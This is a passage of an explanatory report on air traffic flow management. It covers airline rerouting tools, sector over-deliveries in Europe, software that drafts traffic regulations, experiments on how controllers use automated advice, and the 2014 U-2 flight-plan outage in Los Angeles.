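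These figures don't include how many requests controllers received, how many they refused or how long each took. The trial's questionnaires went to airline staff, not controllers. The accounts of Flyways by Kahn, Rose and FLYING don't include counts of requests or refusals either.

In NASA's data, the earlier version of *Dynamic Weather Routes* found potential savings for about 15,000 flights in the Fort Worth center's airspace in 2013, or 41 a day. If every airline had the tool, evaluated every suggestion and accepted 62 percent, controllers there would get roughly 25 requests a day. That would be manageable on an ordinary day, with the requests spread across the center's many sectors. It would be harder if ten came in one hour of a storm, to two or three sectors where pilots were already asking to fly around clouds.

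McNally, Gong and Sahlman thought digital messages could increase American's savings about fourfold by making each request quicker to send and answer. Their calculation assumed that the airline would act on every suggestion instead of 22 percent of them, so controllers would get more than four times as many requests. It also assumed that flights would still achieve the same share of the savings.

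Dealing with several flights at once could reduce the work. During the trial, American's coordinators made separate requests for three flights, then asked the Command Center to take flights off the reroute because the storm had moved far enough east. One coordinator estimated that this saved later flights 40 to 45 minutes in total. NASA also worked on software to find one new route for a group of flights. *Subject Matter Expert Evaluation of Multi-Flight Common Route Advisories*, by Bilimoria, Hayashi and Sheth, describes a laboratory study in which five traffic flow specialists evaluated the software's suggestions.

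### When several airlines want the same gap

A shortcut that is safe for one flight may not have room for every flight that could use it. On one day of the trial, four American Airlines flights left Dallas/Fort Worth about 15 minutes apart on the same detour to the west. The software found similar shortcuts for all four, each saving seven to ten minutes, but no dispatcher was available to pass them on. The Fort Worth center gave the third flight nearly the same shortcut anyway, and the other three flew the whole detour. Because the flights were so far apart, all four could perhaps have taken the shortcut.

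Suppose instead that a gap between two storms has room for ten more flights in the next hour, and three airlines each have six flights that would benefit. Each airline's software checks the traffic already planned through the gap, finds ten free places and recommends the route for all six flights. The FAA then gets 18 requests and has to turn down eight. If the requests arrive several minutes apart, the software can account for the earlier ones, but then the airline that asks first gets the most places. CTOP avoids this because the FAA assigns the slots, but neither Flyways nor Dynamic Weather Routes can reserve space.

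Buckendorf told Kahn that Flyways should work better for every airline as more of them join, because it will have more data and everyone benefits from less congestion. A supplier that knew all 18 flights' plans could spot the problem before anyone sent a request. It would then have to decide which of its customers got the ten places, and Kahn's article doesn't describe a method for that.

NASA's evidence on congestion is mixed. McNally, Sheth and colleagues examined the 83 routes that American's staff accepted in the first three months, including 12 the staff had found themselves. They compared the congestion predicted on each new route with the congestion the flight actually met. The new route made no difference for 65 flights and would have avoided a full sector for eight, but it was predicted to take the other ten into a full sector that they otherwise missed. For seven of those ten, the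 full sector was at least 30 minutes ahead, so the request was within the trial's rules, but a controller farther along the route would have had to handle the extra aircraft.

A later analysis estimated that congestion would fall by 19 to 38 percent if all flights took the shortcuts instead of their usual detours (*Dynamic Weather Routes*, earlier version). This is plausible, because standard detours put many flights on the same few routes. But a fall in overall congestion could leave too many aircraft in one gap. Researchers have measured overloads after rerouting in Europe, but the American trial couldn't show what happens when airlines compete for a gap, because only one airline had the tool.

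## Rerouting and overloaded sectors in the European network

Europe's traffic managers count how often a protected sector receives more aircraft than its controllers were told to expect, a measure the American trial lacked. The Network Manager, run for 43 countries by EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organization in Brussels, is responsible for preventing this. It does roughly what the Command Center does in the United States, but the control centers belong to the countries. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) put traffic at 11.1 million flights in 2025. In one week of July 2026, flow restrictions delayed 6,617 flights a day, or 18 percent of the total, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026).

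### Limits, slots and reroutes

Each control center has a flow management desk staffed by local traffic managers. Under the Network Manager's handbook, Pierre's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), these managers make the final decision on a limit in their own airspace if they and the Network Manager can't agree. The Network Manager decides on reroutes and altitude caps that affect several centers.

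Before delaying flights, both sides are supposed to consider whether the center could open another sector or some traffic could move to airspace with spare capacity. If that isn't enough, the center asks for a "regulation", a temporary limit on traffic. It specifies a place, a time window, the flights it covers and the number that may enter per hour. As in an American airspace flow program, software then gives each flight a takeoff time, in the order they were due to arrive.

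A reroute for a single flight is normally a proposal to the airline. When a flight faces a long delay, staff can run a what-if calculation that compares other routes by delay, distance, fuel and the fees countries charge for using their airspace. They check that the situation is unlikely to improve in the next couple of hours, decide how many flights to move, consult the centers that could be heavily affected, and then send the proposal.

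For larger flows, staff use reroutes prepared in advance, called "scenarios", like those in the FAA's National Playbook. Some are advisory and others mandatory. A scenario should normally start at least three hours ahead and, where possible, apply to flights at least two hours from leaving the gate, so that airlines have time to file new plans. On the day of the flights, staff must check which sectors would gain traffic. If a center refuses the extra flights, the Network Manager must reject the scenario, whereas in the United States the Command Center has the final say.

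Much of the remaining work is case by case. The Network Manager's online helpdesk received 17,700 requests in February 2026, about 630 a day, including 11,300 from airlines, according to EUROCONTROL's *Monthly Network Operations Report* (2026). Each request that staff processed saved an average of 30 minutes of delay.

### More aircraft than planned

A limit protects a sector only if flights arrive roughly where and when planned. EUROCONTROL counts an over-delivery when the number of aircraft entering a regulated sector exceeds the hourly limit by more than 10 percent. With a limit of 40 an hour, an over-delivery starts at 45 entries.

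The head of the Network Manager's safety unit explained the counting method in a set of conference slides (Licu (2017), *Trade-offs and complexity/Over-deliveries*). Staff count aircraft in overlapping one-hour periods that start every 20 minutes, so they don't miss a surge from 9:40 to 10:20 because it is split between two hours with normal counts. Some of the surplus aircraft were not due to enter the sector. Others were due before or after the regulation but were late or early, or they arrived during it but bunched together.

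The causes in Licu's chart add up to about 12 percent for 2014 and 11 percent for 2016, but it is unclear from the slides whether these are percentages of regulations or of hourly counts. These rates are also ten years old. The more recent figures cover the causes of over-deliveries, so they don't show whether the problem has grown.

Altitude changes are one cause of overloaded sectors. EUROCONTROL estimated that in June and July 2025 an average of 1,918 flights a day, about one in 18, left their planned level and entered regulated airspace for reasons other than weather. Pring (2025) reports the estimate in *Why flight plan adherence matters*, an article for CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers. Many of these flights probably did no harm, since one extra aircraft rarely pushes a sector 10 percent over its rate. In 2008, the actual level differed from the plan in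 35 percent of reported over-deliveries, according to SKYbrary's *Sector Over-Deliveries Due to Non-Adherence* (2022), which reproduces a EUROCONTROL safety alert from 2009.

Pilots and controllers usually have good reasons to deviate from the filed plan. A pilot asks for a higher level to save fuel or a shortcut to make up time, and the controller agrees because it helps the flight and may also reduce the work in that sector. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, points out in *Adherence to filed flight plans* that Europe has no formal requirement to fly the filed plan, and that neither the pilot nor the controller can see the effect on later sectors. According to SKYbrary, controllers usually don't know which flights are subject to flow restrictions either.

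A few airlines may be exploiting this. Respondents to the 2009 alert mentioned operators that filed a route or level to get a better takeoff slot, planning to ask for a different one once airborne. Such an operator gains by disadvantaging others, as does an airline that hides a route from CTOP, but it also burdens a controller, who gets an aircraft that isn't in the count.

Over 20 years, the share of regulated summer flights that took off outside their permitted slot window fell from 21.3 percent to 5.6 percent, according to the trade site ATC Network. European rules require airports to provide an explanation if their share reaches 20 percent, according to ANS Performance's *ATFM slot adherence*.

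Forecasts of takeoff times are still fairly rough. The Network Manager monitors them at 33 airports that share their departure planning with it. In February 2026, the average error was 10.5 minutes, ranging from 8.5 minutes at Palma de Mallorca to 13.2 at Madrid. The average error was 13.1 minutes in January, when the weather was worse. A flight that leaves ten minutes late will often reach a sector about ten minutes late too.

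According to Pring, EUROCONTROL estimates that delays across the network would fall by 5 to 10 percent if flights kept to their plans except in bad weather. EUROCONTROL made "disciplined flight plan execution" one of its priorities for summer 2026 (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

### The uncertain link to safety

Over-deliveries are considered dangerous mainly because of their effect on workload. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives the usual argument that exceeding a sector's limit makes human error more likely. The control providers that responded to the 2009 alert also considered unplanned traffic a safety concern because it increases workload.

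This is plausible, but neither SKYbrary nor Licu reports how often aircraft came too close together during an over-delivery, or how many safety reports controllers filed. In 2017 the Network Manager was still treating over-deliveries as an indicator of capacity. Licu asked whether they should also be a safety indicator and whether reducing them would make the system safer, and said his unit was "still looking into it".

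Safety reports alone might not settle the question. Controllers may be more likely to report an hour with more traffic than planned, even if nothing went wrong. Over-deliveries may also be more common in storms, which make a sector harder to work at any traffic level.

The 10 percent threshold doesn't mark the point where a sector becomes unsafe, either. Some providers told EUROCONTROL that they kept about 5 to 10 percent of their capacity in reserve for flights that don't follow their plans. If a sector's controllers can handle 44 flights an hour and the center declares 40, then 45 flights would be 12.5 percent over the declared capacity but only one more than the controllers can handle. The reserve protects controllers, but it also delays flights on days when all flights keep to their plans. Pring describes a similar reaction, in which a center accepts fewer flights in the days after it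 has had unplanned traffic.

An hourly count can also miss an overload. If 40 flights enter a sector evenly over an hour and each stays 12 minutes, about eight are inside at any moment. If 14 of the 40 arrive within the same ten minutes, all 14 are inside together, though the hourly total is still within the limit. Occupancy, the number of aircraft inside a sector at once, is closer to what a controller has to deal with. Several centers, including Lisbon, Bordeaux and Maastricht, tried occupancy regulations in February 2026. The Lisbon trials caused 2,963 minutes of delay that month.

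En-route delays fell by 34 percent in summer 2025 compared with the year before (EUROCONTROL, 2025), but delay measures how long flights were held back. A center could reduce it by opening more sectors or by accepting more risk, so delay figures provide little information about rerouting or sector overload.

### How rerouting can move an overload

Rerouting can overload a sector even if every flight follows its new plan exactly. In an illustrative example, three sectors each have a limit of 40 flights between ten and eleven o'clock. The forecast for that hour is 49 flights in West, 36 in East, which is next to West, and 28 in South, which is farther away. Rerouting a flight through East adds four minutes, and rerouting it through South adds nine.

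Nine flights have to leave West. For the first one, the software adds one to East's forecast of 36 and gets 37, which is under the limit, so it recommends East. It uses the same forecast for the other eight flights, so all nine pass the check and East ends up with 45. If East had a regulation at 40, this would be an over-delivery.

To prevent this, the software has to add each flight to the count before considering the next. The first four flights then go through East and bring its count to 40. A fifth would make 41, so the software sends the remaining five through South.

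| | Limit | Original forecast | Nine reroutes, same forecast | Nine reroutes, count updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 40 | 49 | 40 | 40 |
| East | 40 | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| South | 40 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Extra flying, minutes | – | – | 36 | 61 |

Updating the count adds 25 minutes of flying, which is the price of keeping East within its limit. CTOP already works this way.

Updating the count is harder when airlines can decline a reroute. If the software counts East's four places as taken when it sends the proposals, and two airlines decline, West still has two flights too many while East has two empty places. If the software waits for the answers before changing the count, it may offer East's last place to several airlines at once.

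### What late takeoffs do to the repair

The updated plan leaves East exactly full, so it depends on a forecast that can easily be off by ten minutes. Suppose seven flights are due to enter East between 9:50 and 10:00, another seven are due between 10:50 and 11:00, and each flight has an even chance of running ten minutes late. Late flights from the first group would enter during the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, and late flights from the second group would enter after it.

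The two effects cancel out on average, so the expected count is still 40. But there is a 40 percent chance that more flights slip in than out, which would put East over its limit. The chance of 45 or more is under 1 percent, compared with 60 percent if the software never updates the count, so updating is well worth doing.

The software could leave some room in East by stopping at 38 flights and sending two more through South. This would reduce the chance of going over 40 to 9 percent and add another ten minutes of flying in total. The two empty places are 5 percent of East's capacity, which is at the low end of the reserve that some European providers described.

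This calculation is optimistic because it treats each flight's lateness as independent, whereas fog at one airport can delay a group of flights together. If the seven flights due before ten o'clock all leave late and the later seven are on time, East gets 47 flights, or 45 if the two places are left empty.

Rechecking the count closer to the time would catch some of these errors. However, scenarios normally need three hours' notice, and by the time the forecast is reliable, many of the flights will have left. Staff can still delay selected flights on the ground, a measure the handbook calls cherry-picking. The sector's controllers have to handle any overload that remains.

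### Software that drafts the limits

Traffic managers can make the same mistake as the software in the example. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a storm over central Europe in which traffic managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich, working from the same forecast, each limit traffic to protect their own sectors. But holding a flight on the ground to protect Munich's sectors also changes when it reaches Vienna's, so the traffic managers in Vienna have planned around outdated flight times.

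The Network Manager's software then applies all the regulations together, and a flight that falls under two of them gets the longer delay. If Munich's regulation would delay a flight by 10 minutes and Vienna's by 25, the flight waits 25 minutes and reaches Munich 15 minutes after its slot there. Hoang and colleagues call this "regulation cascading". In one of their tests, it removed up to half of a plan's potential effect.

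Their software drafts regulations one after another. It picks an overloaded sector, proposes a limit on particular flows through it, calculates the resulting delays and updates every affected flight before looking for the next overload. It chooses a sequence of regulations using a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. The search tries many sequences and scores each one, counting one excess entry as ten minutes of delay. Because the software searches each day's traffic afresh instead of copying traffic managers' past decisions, it avoids the outdated precedents that could affect NASA's models of acceptable routes.

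Hoang and colleagues tested it on EUROCONTROL's records of planned flights for seven days in July and August 2023, each with between 22,429 and 24,833 flights. They compared it with an earlier version and three other methods. Simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm are both general-purpose search techniques, which here adjusted the delays of individual flights. The simplest method capped each overloaded sector at its limit, starting with the worst. These are averages per day, calculated from the published results:

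| Method | Change in excess entries | Total delay, minutes | Flights delayed | Delay per delayed flight, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Zero 2 | −1,451 | 9,056 | 260 | 35 |
| Earlier version | −1,328 | 8,411 | 234 | 36 |
| Simulated annealing | −507 | 1,603 | 396 | 4 |
| Genetic algorithm | −108 | 364 | 89 | 4 |
| Capping each overloaded sector | +16,100 | 361,558 | 1,870 | 193 |

Capping made the overloads worse on all seven days. Dealing with the sectors in order isn't enough if each limit applies to every flight through the sector, including those whose delay causes problems elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues report that EUROCONTROL's guidance warns against such blanket limits.

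Regulation Zero 2 removed almost three times as many excess entries as simulated annealing, but it needed about twice as much delay per entry removed. It also concentrated the delay on fewer flights, which waited an average of 35 minutes instead of four. Hoang and colleagues suspect that the extra delay comes from keeping flights in the order they planned to arrive, which airlines are used to and regard as fair, but say they don't know the exact mechanism. Giving delay a higher weight might also change the comparison.

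The biggest gap in the test is that none of the baselines was the set of regulations traffic managers used on those seven days, so the results don't show that the software would do better than the managers did. The tests also used planned flights, so they provide little evidence of how well the plans would work with late takeoffs and unplanned changes of level. Each run took two hours or more on a server with 16 processor cores in use, which would be acceptable for planning the day before but too slow for responding when a storm changes direction.

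Regulation Zero 2 is still at the research stage. According to Hoang and colleagues, experts design the regulations by hand almost everywhere, and software only calculates the resulting delays. The Network Manager's handbook describes tools that support this manual work. One forecasts traffic up to six days ahead from past flights and expected demand, and another simulates a measure before staff apply it. Local traffic managers can submit a proposed regulation electronically, and someone at the Network Manager reviews it and accepts or rejects it.

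*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* describes a method that plans changes to the sectors themselves along with flight delays and reroutes. It uses logic programming rather than machine learning, searching for a plan that satisfies a set of written rules. In the earlier example, opening a second sector in West could make all nine reroutes unnecessary, if the center had the controllers to staff it.

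Hoang and colleagues designed their software to work with the existing slot system, partly to avoid retraining staff and recertifying the system. Its draft plans could in principle go through the same review as a local desk's proposals. But a reviewer would find it harder to consider the regulations in a plan one at a time, because each assumes that the earlier ones are in force. If a traffic manager rejected the third regulation in a plan of 20, the traffic used to calculate the 17 later ones would change, and the software would have to recalculate them.

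## Experiments on how controllers use automated advice

In most of the systems described so far, a person reviews the software's recommendations. A traffic manager approves a reroute, a dispatcher accepts a shortcut, or someone at Europe's Network Manager checks a proposed regulation. This review protects against bad recommendations only if the person notices them.

Experiments can be better than live trials for testing how controllers use automated advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can see how the same people perform without advice. But most of the experiments involve controllers keeping aircraft apart over the next few minutes, whereas a traffic manager plans hours ahead.

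### When the aid is wrong

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detects aircraft on course to come too close to each other. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would take over some decisions about their routes.

In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate and made controllers worse at detecting a particular conflict, which they had the skill to find without it.

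Controllers can still do better overall with an aid, even if they are poor at catching its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that controllers working alone notice 90 percent of conflicts. With an aid, they notice 99 percent of the conflicts it flags but only 60 percent of those it misses. If the aid misses one conflict in 50, they notice about 98 percent overall. The aid would have to miss almost one in four before they did better without it. However, the 2 percent of conflicts that the aid misses would account for 45 percent of those that controllers fail to notice.

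The second experiment's result concerns a single conflict, a common limitation in this research. Controllers come to rely on an aid only if it is usually right, so researchers can't make it fail often, and each participant provides very little data on failures.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and proposed that complacency and automation bias have the same cause. A person with several tasks has to divide attention between them. If an aid is usually right, checking it takes attention away from the other tasks and rarely finds anything, so the person checks less. When nothing bad happens, checking seems unnecessary, and the person checks even less, until the aid makes a mistake that matters.

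According to this account, the problem should be worst when people are busy, and the evidence supports that. In laboratory studies, people were usually good at spotting failures when monitoring the automation was their only task, and much worse when they also had manual tasks. Even when people look at the information that contradicts the aid, some don't take it in, so a record that a traffic manager opened the right screen wouldn't prove that the manager had checked the recommendation.

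Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. However, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that teaching people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, though no better at noticing problems the software had failed to report. Telling traffic managers to be skeptical might therefore help when the software recommends a bad reroute, but not when it fails to predict an overloaded sector.

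Letting people experience an aid's failures may be a better way to get them to check its advice than warning them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although the training didn't completely remove the risk of relying on it too much. A simulator could give traffic managers the same experience by including a few bad recommendations in a practice storm. The effect might wear off after months of good advice, but a short laboratory study can't test this.

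### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People can also lose the benefit of good advice by ignoring it. In the doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) noted that several attempts to automate conflict resolution had failed because controllers didn't accept the software. One possible reason is that the software chose mathematically efficient solutions, such as the shortest route, while controllers relied on rules of thumb.

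In a project called MUFASA, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested what would happen if software solved each conflict exactly as the controller would. They had no software that could do this, so they simulated it. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand. In the fourth week, they worked on the same conflicts again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently but safely.

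The researchers disguised the repetition by rotating the traffic picture and renaming the entry and exit points. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they hadn't recognized their own solutions. Each scenario lasted two minutes and ran at four times normal speed, and controllers had 15 seconds to respond to the advice.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution | Busy scenarios | Quieter scenarios |
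|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

Controllers clearly preferred advice that matched their own style. They still accepted more than half of the colleagues' solutions, so they weren't simply refusing anything unfamiliar. Overall, they accepted 337 of 512 pieces of advice. The 512 pieces work out to 32 per controller, though Westin describes each controller working through only 16 scenarios with advice.

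The difference between busy and quieter scenarios is nearly as large but harder to interpret. Controllers may find advice more useful when they are busy, or they may check it less. Several said that the display made them reactive and that they cut short their assessment of conflicts when the workload was high, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account. But the busy scenarios also contained different conflicts, and the advice may have suited those better.

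Controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project. The summary suggests this might be because they solve the same problem differently from one week to the next, or because they dislike advice from any source, including a colleague.

The follow-up studies support the first explanation more than the second. Westin told five experienced controllers that their advice came either from a person or from a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in a questionnaire, but this made no difference to what they did in the simulation. Westin also found that controllers who solved repeated conflicts by hand were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not in details such as which way to turn or how far. They also disagreed with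 one another about the best approach.

The Shannon controllers may have had less settled habits than controllers elsewhere. They averaged two and a half years in the job, three were still trainees, and one worked in a tower rather than en route, although Westin calls them experienced.

### What a rejection rate can hide

All the advice in MUFASA was workable, so the experiment didn't test whether controllers would catch bad advice. Controllers still rejected a lot of the workable advice, which makes rejection rates hard to interpret.

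Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are bad. If the people reviewing them reject good recommendations at the MUFASA rate of 34 percent, they will turn down about 335 of the 980 good ones. The overall rejection rate will be about 33.5 percent if they catch none of the bad ones and about 35.5 percent if they catch all 20. A manager looking at the overall rate could easily miss the difference, and could take either figure as evidence that people were reviewing the recommendations carefully.

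In the trials of reroute advice, the acceptance rates at American and Alaska measure how often staff agreed with the software. Finding out whether staff were right would require examining individual decisions, including those to accept a recommendation.

Controllers could become more likely to accept advice from software that imitates them, even if the advice is no better. Westin warned that personalized systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. An aid that copies a controller's habits will also tend to suggest the same mistakes the controller would make, so it can't serve as an independent check. Imitation could also make teamwork harder, since controllers who work together or hand over a sector need to predict each other's actions.

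### Advice that is personal or explained

MAHALO, a later European project, used real machine learning for some of its advice and tested whether explanations helped. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues reported on trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The Italian controllers averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5, much more than the Shannon group.

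Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised them how to turn one of two conflicting aircraft. The agent gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own usual solution, and group advice followed the group's typical solution. Optimized advice was designed to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

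The researchers also varied how much explanation came with the advice. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the recommended heading. At the next level, they also saw a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict. At the highest, they got a text explanation as well, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Controllers could change the recommended heading before using it. The table shows which advice they agreed with more, and the average difference, in nautical miles, between the passing distance the software proposed and the one they chose.

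| Trial | Preferred advice | Change to personal advice | Change to group advice | Change to optimized advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimized | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Italy, second conflict | Depended on the explanation | – | – | – |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimized | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | – | – | – |

Westin and colleagues concluded that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but these results are mixed. For the first conflict in Italy, controllers preferred the optimized advice to advice based on their own past solutions. The personalized advice may not have closely matched how each controller worked, because the researchers didn't have enough data to train individual models. Instead, they worked out each controller's usual solution from six attempts at the same conflict, and most controllers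 had varied their solutions.

The optimized advice also differed between the countries, leaving about seven miles between the aircraft in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. Controllers must normally maintain at least five miles, and those in Sweden may have considered ten wasteful. When given the full explanation, the Swedish controllers whose usual margin was furthest from the optimized advice for the second conflict typically cut the distance by more than three miles, to about seven. Overriding the advice therefore isn't always the more cautious choice.

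The passing distance seems to matter to controllers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual passing distance was to that of the optimized advice, and compared the groups on seven measures. With four combinations of country and conflict and three levels of explanation, this allows 84 comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance. One of the 11 went in the opposite direction from the rest.

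Explanations had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less favorably when they had more information. Westin and colleagues suggested that knowing the planned distance let controllers compare it with their preferred distance, which gave some of them a new reason to disagree. They argued that an explanation should help people judge whether advice is suitable, even if this makes them accept it less often.

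That is a better goal for safety than acceptance, but MAHALO didn't measure whether controllers made better judgments. Its advice differed in style and efficiency, and the researchers didn't include advice they knew to be unsafe. The simulation also paused after each response so that controllers could rate the advice. In Italy the controllers had no reject button, although they could change the aircraft's heading or altitude instead.

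The MAHALO project's terms can obscure the difference between familiar and correct advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes four kinds of AI. Advice that matches the controller's preference and comes with an explanation is "Perfect AI", which is "doing the right thing". Unfamiliar advice with an explanation is "Peculiar AI". The scheme has no category for wrong advice that matches the controller's habits and has a convincing explanation, which is probably the hardest kind to catch.

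CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from the EU's research information service, reports that the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first. Metzger and Parasuraman's result suggests that intending to check may not be enough. The MAHALO controllers used the software for only a few hours, so they had little time to become complacent.

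A few hours is also too short to study loss of skill. Controllers who rely on an aid for years may get slower at finding conflicts without it, and newer controllers may never get much practice. Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO followed controllers for anywhere near that long, so they can't show how well controllers would cope if the software failed after years of reliable service.

Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who manages human performance at Austria's air traffic control provider, told CANSO in 2025 that a few providers had tools for forecasting traffic complexity and supporting decisions in early use or "shadow trials". In a shadow trial, the software runs alongside live operations without affecting them. That would let researchers compare its recommendations with people's unaided decisions, but it wouldn't show how people behave once they rely on it. Trampitsch-Vink thought automation should give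 people more time and never take accountability away from them. If they remain accountable for recommendations they have no time to check, the software could leave them worse off.

### From minutes to hours

Traffic managers have some advantages over the controllers in these experiments. The controllers in MUFASA had 15 seconds to respond, whereas a traffic manager looking two hours ahead can estimate the effects of a reroute, compare it with alternatives and phone the neighboring center. The manager can also often correct a mistake by canceling the reroute or changing a rate before most of the flights take off.

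More people also see a flow decision before it reaches an aircraft. A reroute across several centers may go through a traffic manager, the Command Center, an airline dispatcher, and finally a controller and pilot. If four people each had a 50% chance of catching a mistake independently, one mistake in 16 would get past all of them.

But their judgments are unlikely to be independent. If all four rely on the same forecast, an error in it could mislead everyone. Each may also assume that someone else has checked. Skitka and colleagues found that teams were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems the software hadn't reported and to follow its wrong advice. Their teams sat together in a laboratory and had the same information. A dispatcher and a traffic manager have different information and priorities, so they may do better. The dispatcher might notice that a flight lacks the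 fuel for a detour, for example, but would have no reason to know that the detour leads into an overloaded sector.

Some bad flow decisions are also hard to recognize one flight at a time. In the earlier European example, each of the nine reroutes looked acceptable on its own, so a traffic manager would have to review them together to catch the mistake.

Compared with controllers, traffic managers' biggest disadvantage is probably slow and unclear feedback. A controller who misses a conflict usually finds out within minutes, from an alarm or from the aircraft on the screen. A traffic manager who approves a reroute at two o'clock may not know until five whether the storm came. If it didn't, the reroute may still have been sensible given the forecast. If the reroute overloads a sector in another center, that sector's controllers know this best, but they don't work with the traffic manager and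 may not know that software recommended the route.

Traffic managers also get fewer chances than controllers to learn from bad recommendations. If 2 percent of recommendations are seriously wrong, a controller who gets 50 in a shift will see about one bad one. A traffic manager who runs two reroute programs a week will see one about every six months and may not recognize it, and the software may have changed by then.

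The extra time and people should make it easier to catch obvious mistakes, such as a reroute through closed airspace or one too long for a flight's fuel. Plausible mistakes may be harder to catch. If the software recommends a rate of six flights for a sector that can handle only five, nobody may be able to tell from the screen that the number is wrong, and everyone who reviews it may have the same reasons to accept it. This is an inference from research on other tasks. Researchers could test it by giving teams of traffic managers and dispatchers a simulated storm and software that makes a few bad recommendations, then comparing how many the teams caught with how well they planned without the software.

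### What the controllers' federation wants

The international federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA, has a policy on flow management that would help with slow feedback. *CO2 and Non-CO2 Trajectory Optimisation* (2026), a paper for IFATCA's annual conference, includes the policy in full. IFATCA supports flow management if controllers and flow managers help to design local procedures and set the capacity of sectors. It wants the process, including any restrictions, to be transparent to everyone who uses it. It also wants controllers to be able to report when they felt overloaded or when traffic exceeded a sector's capacity, and to get a response.

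These reports could reveal problems that don't show up in traffic counts, such as rerouted flights that cut across a sector's usual flow. They would be most useful alongside traffic records, because busy controllers may not file reports and controllers may disagree about what counts as overload.

The same paper gives an example of why IFATCA wants controllers to be involved in setting capacity. European reviewers surveyed air traffic control providers about free route airspace, where airlines can plan more direct paths instead of following fixed airways. Of the providers that responded, 44 percent reported that controllers' workload had increased, and 20 percent reported that sectors were overloaded more often. Yet 36 percent had raised the declared capacity of their sectors, and only one provider had lowered it. IFATCA considered these answers incompatible and questioned who had calculated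 the capacity, and how.

The providers that raised capacity may not be the ones where workload increased, so we can't conclude from the percentages that any provider made a mistake. Better tools could also let controllers handle more aircraft while working harder. In the survey, providers' experience after the change was less favorable than an earlier simulation that the federation cites had suggested. In that simulation, free routes reduced conflicts and overloads and slightly reduced controllers' tasks, even though sectors became more complex.

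IFATCA has a similar concern about software that plans routes for a single goal. It describes a 2025 study in which Baneshi and colleagues used machine learning to route flights around areas where their contrails would warm the climate. As they gave the climate more weight, some regions became more complex and more potential conflicts arose. IFATCA's policy is that anyone introducing environmental procedures should first consider the added complexity for controllers and deal with it at the planning stage. Software that reroutes flights to save fuel or time could create the same problem if it doesn't account for controllers' workload in the sectors along the new route.

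The flow management policy requires a response to the controller who reports an overload, but it doesn't mention the traffic manager who approved the reroute. If the traffic manager doesn't also receive the report, they can't learn from it and may accept the same recommendation in the next storm.

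## Two outages set off by a single flight plan: Los Angeles 2014 and Britain 2023

Software outages are obvious to everyone in an operations room, unlike wrong recommendations, which a traffic manager may never discover. On April 30, 2014, a single aircraft's flight plan halted a system at the Los Angeles en route center that was handling hundreds of other aircraft. The same thing happened on August 28, 2023, at NATS, the company that runs Britain's en route air traffic control. Both systems followed rules written by programmers and used no machine learning, so engineers could work out afterwards what had happened.

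### A U-2 over Los Angeles

The aircraft in Los Angeles was a U-2, an Air Force spy plane on a training flight. In CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic*, a Pentagon spokesman said the U-2 had the necessary flight plan and that such flights weren't unusual in the area.

The plan was for 60,000 feet, far above any airliner, where the U-2 would have had almost no other aircraft to avoid. But the FAA said in a statement to AOPA that the center's ERAM computer system had processed it as a visual flight below 10,000 feet, with the pilot avoiding other aircraft by looking out for them. ERAM then started calculating routes to keep the U-2 away from aircraft at those altitudes. The calculations used a large amount of memory and interrupted the processing of other flights.

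Unnamed sources gave Reuters a slightly different account, published by Carrier Management (2014). They said the plan contained no altitude. A controller entered the U-2's usual 60,000 feet, but ERAM began checking every altitude from the ground up. The plan was already close to ERAM's data limit for one flight because the U-2 would enter and leave the center's airspace several times. The extra data pushed it over the limit, and ERAM kept restarting and failing. The accounts differ on which altitudes ERAM searched, but in both, a missing or misread altitude greatly enlarged a simple check.

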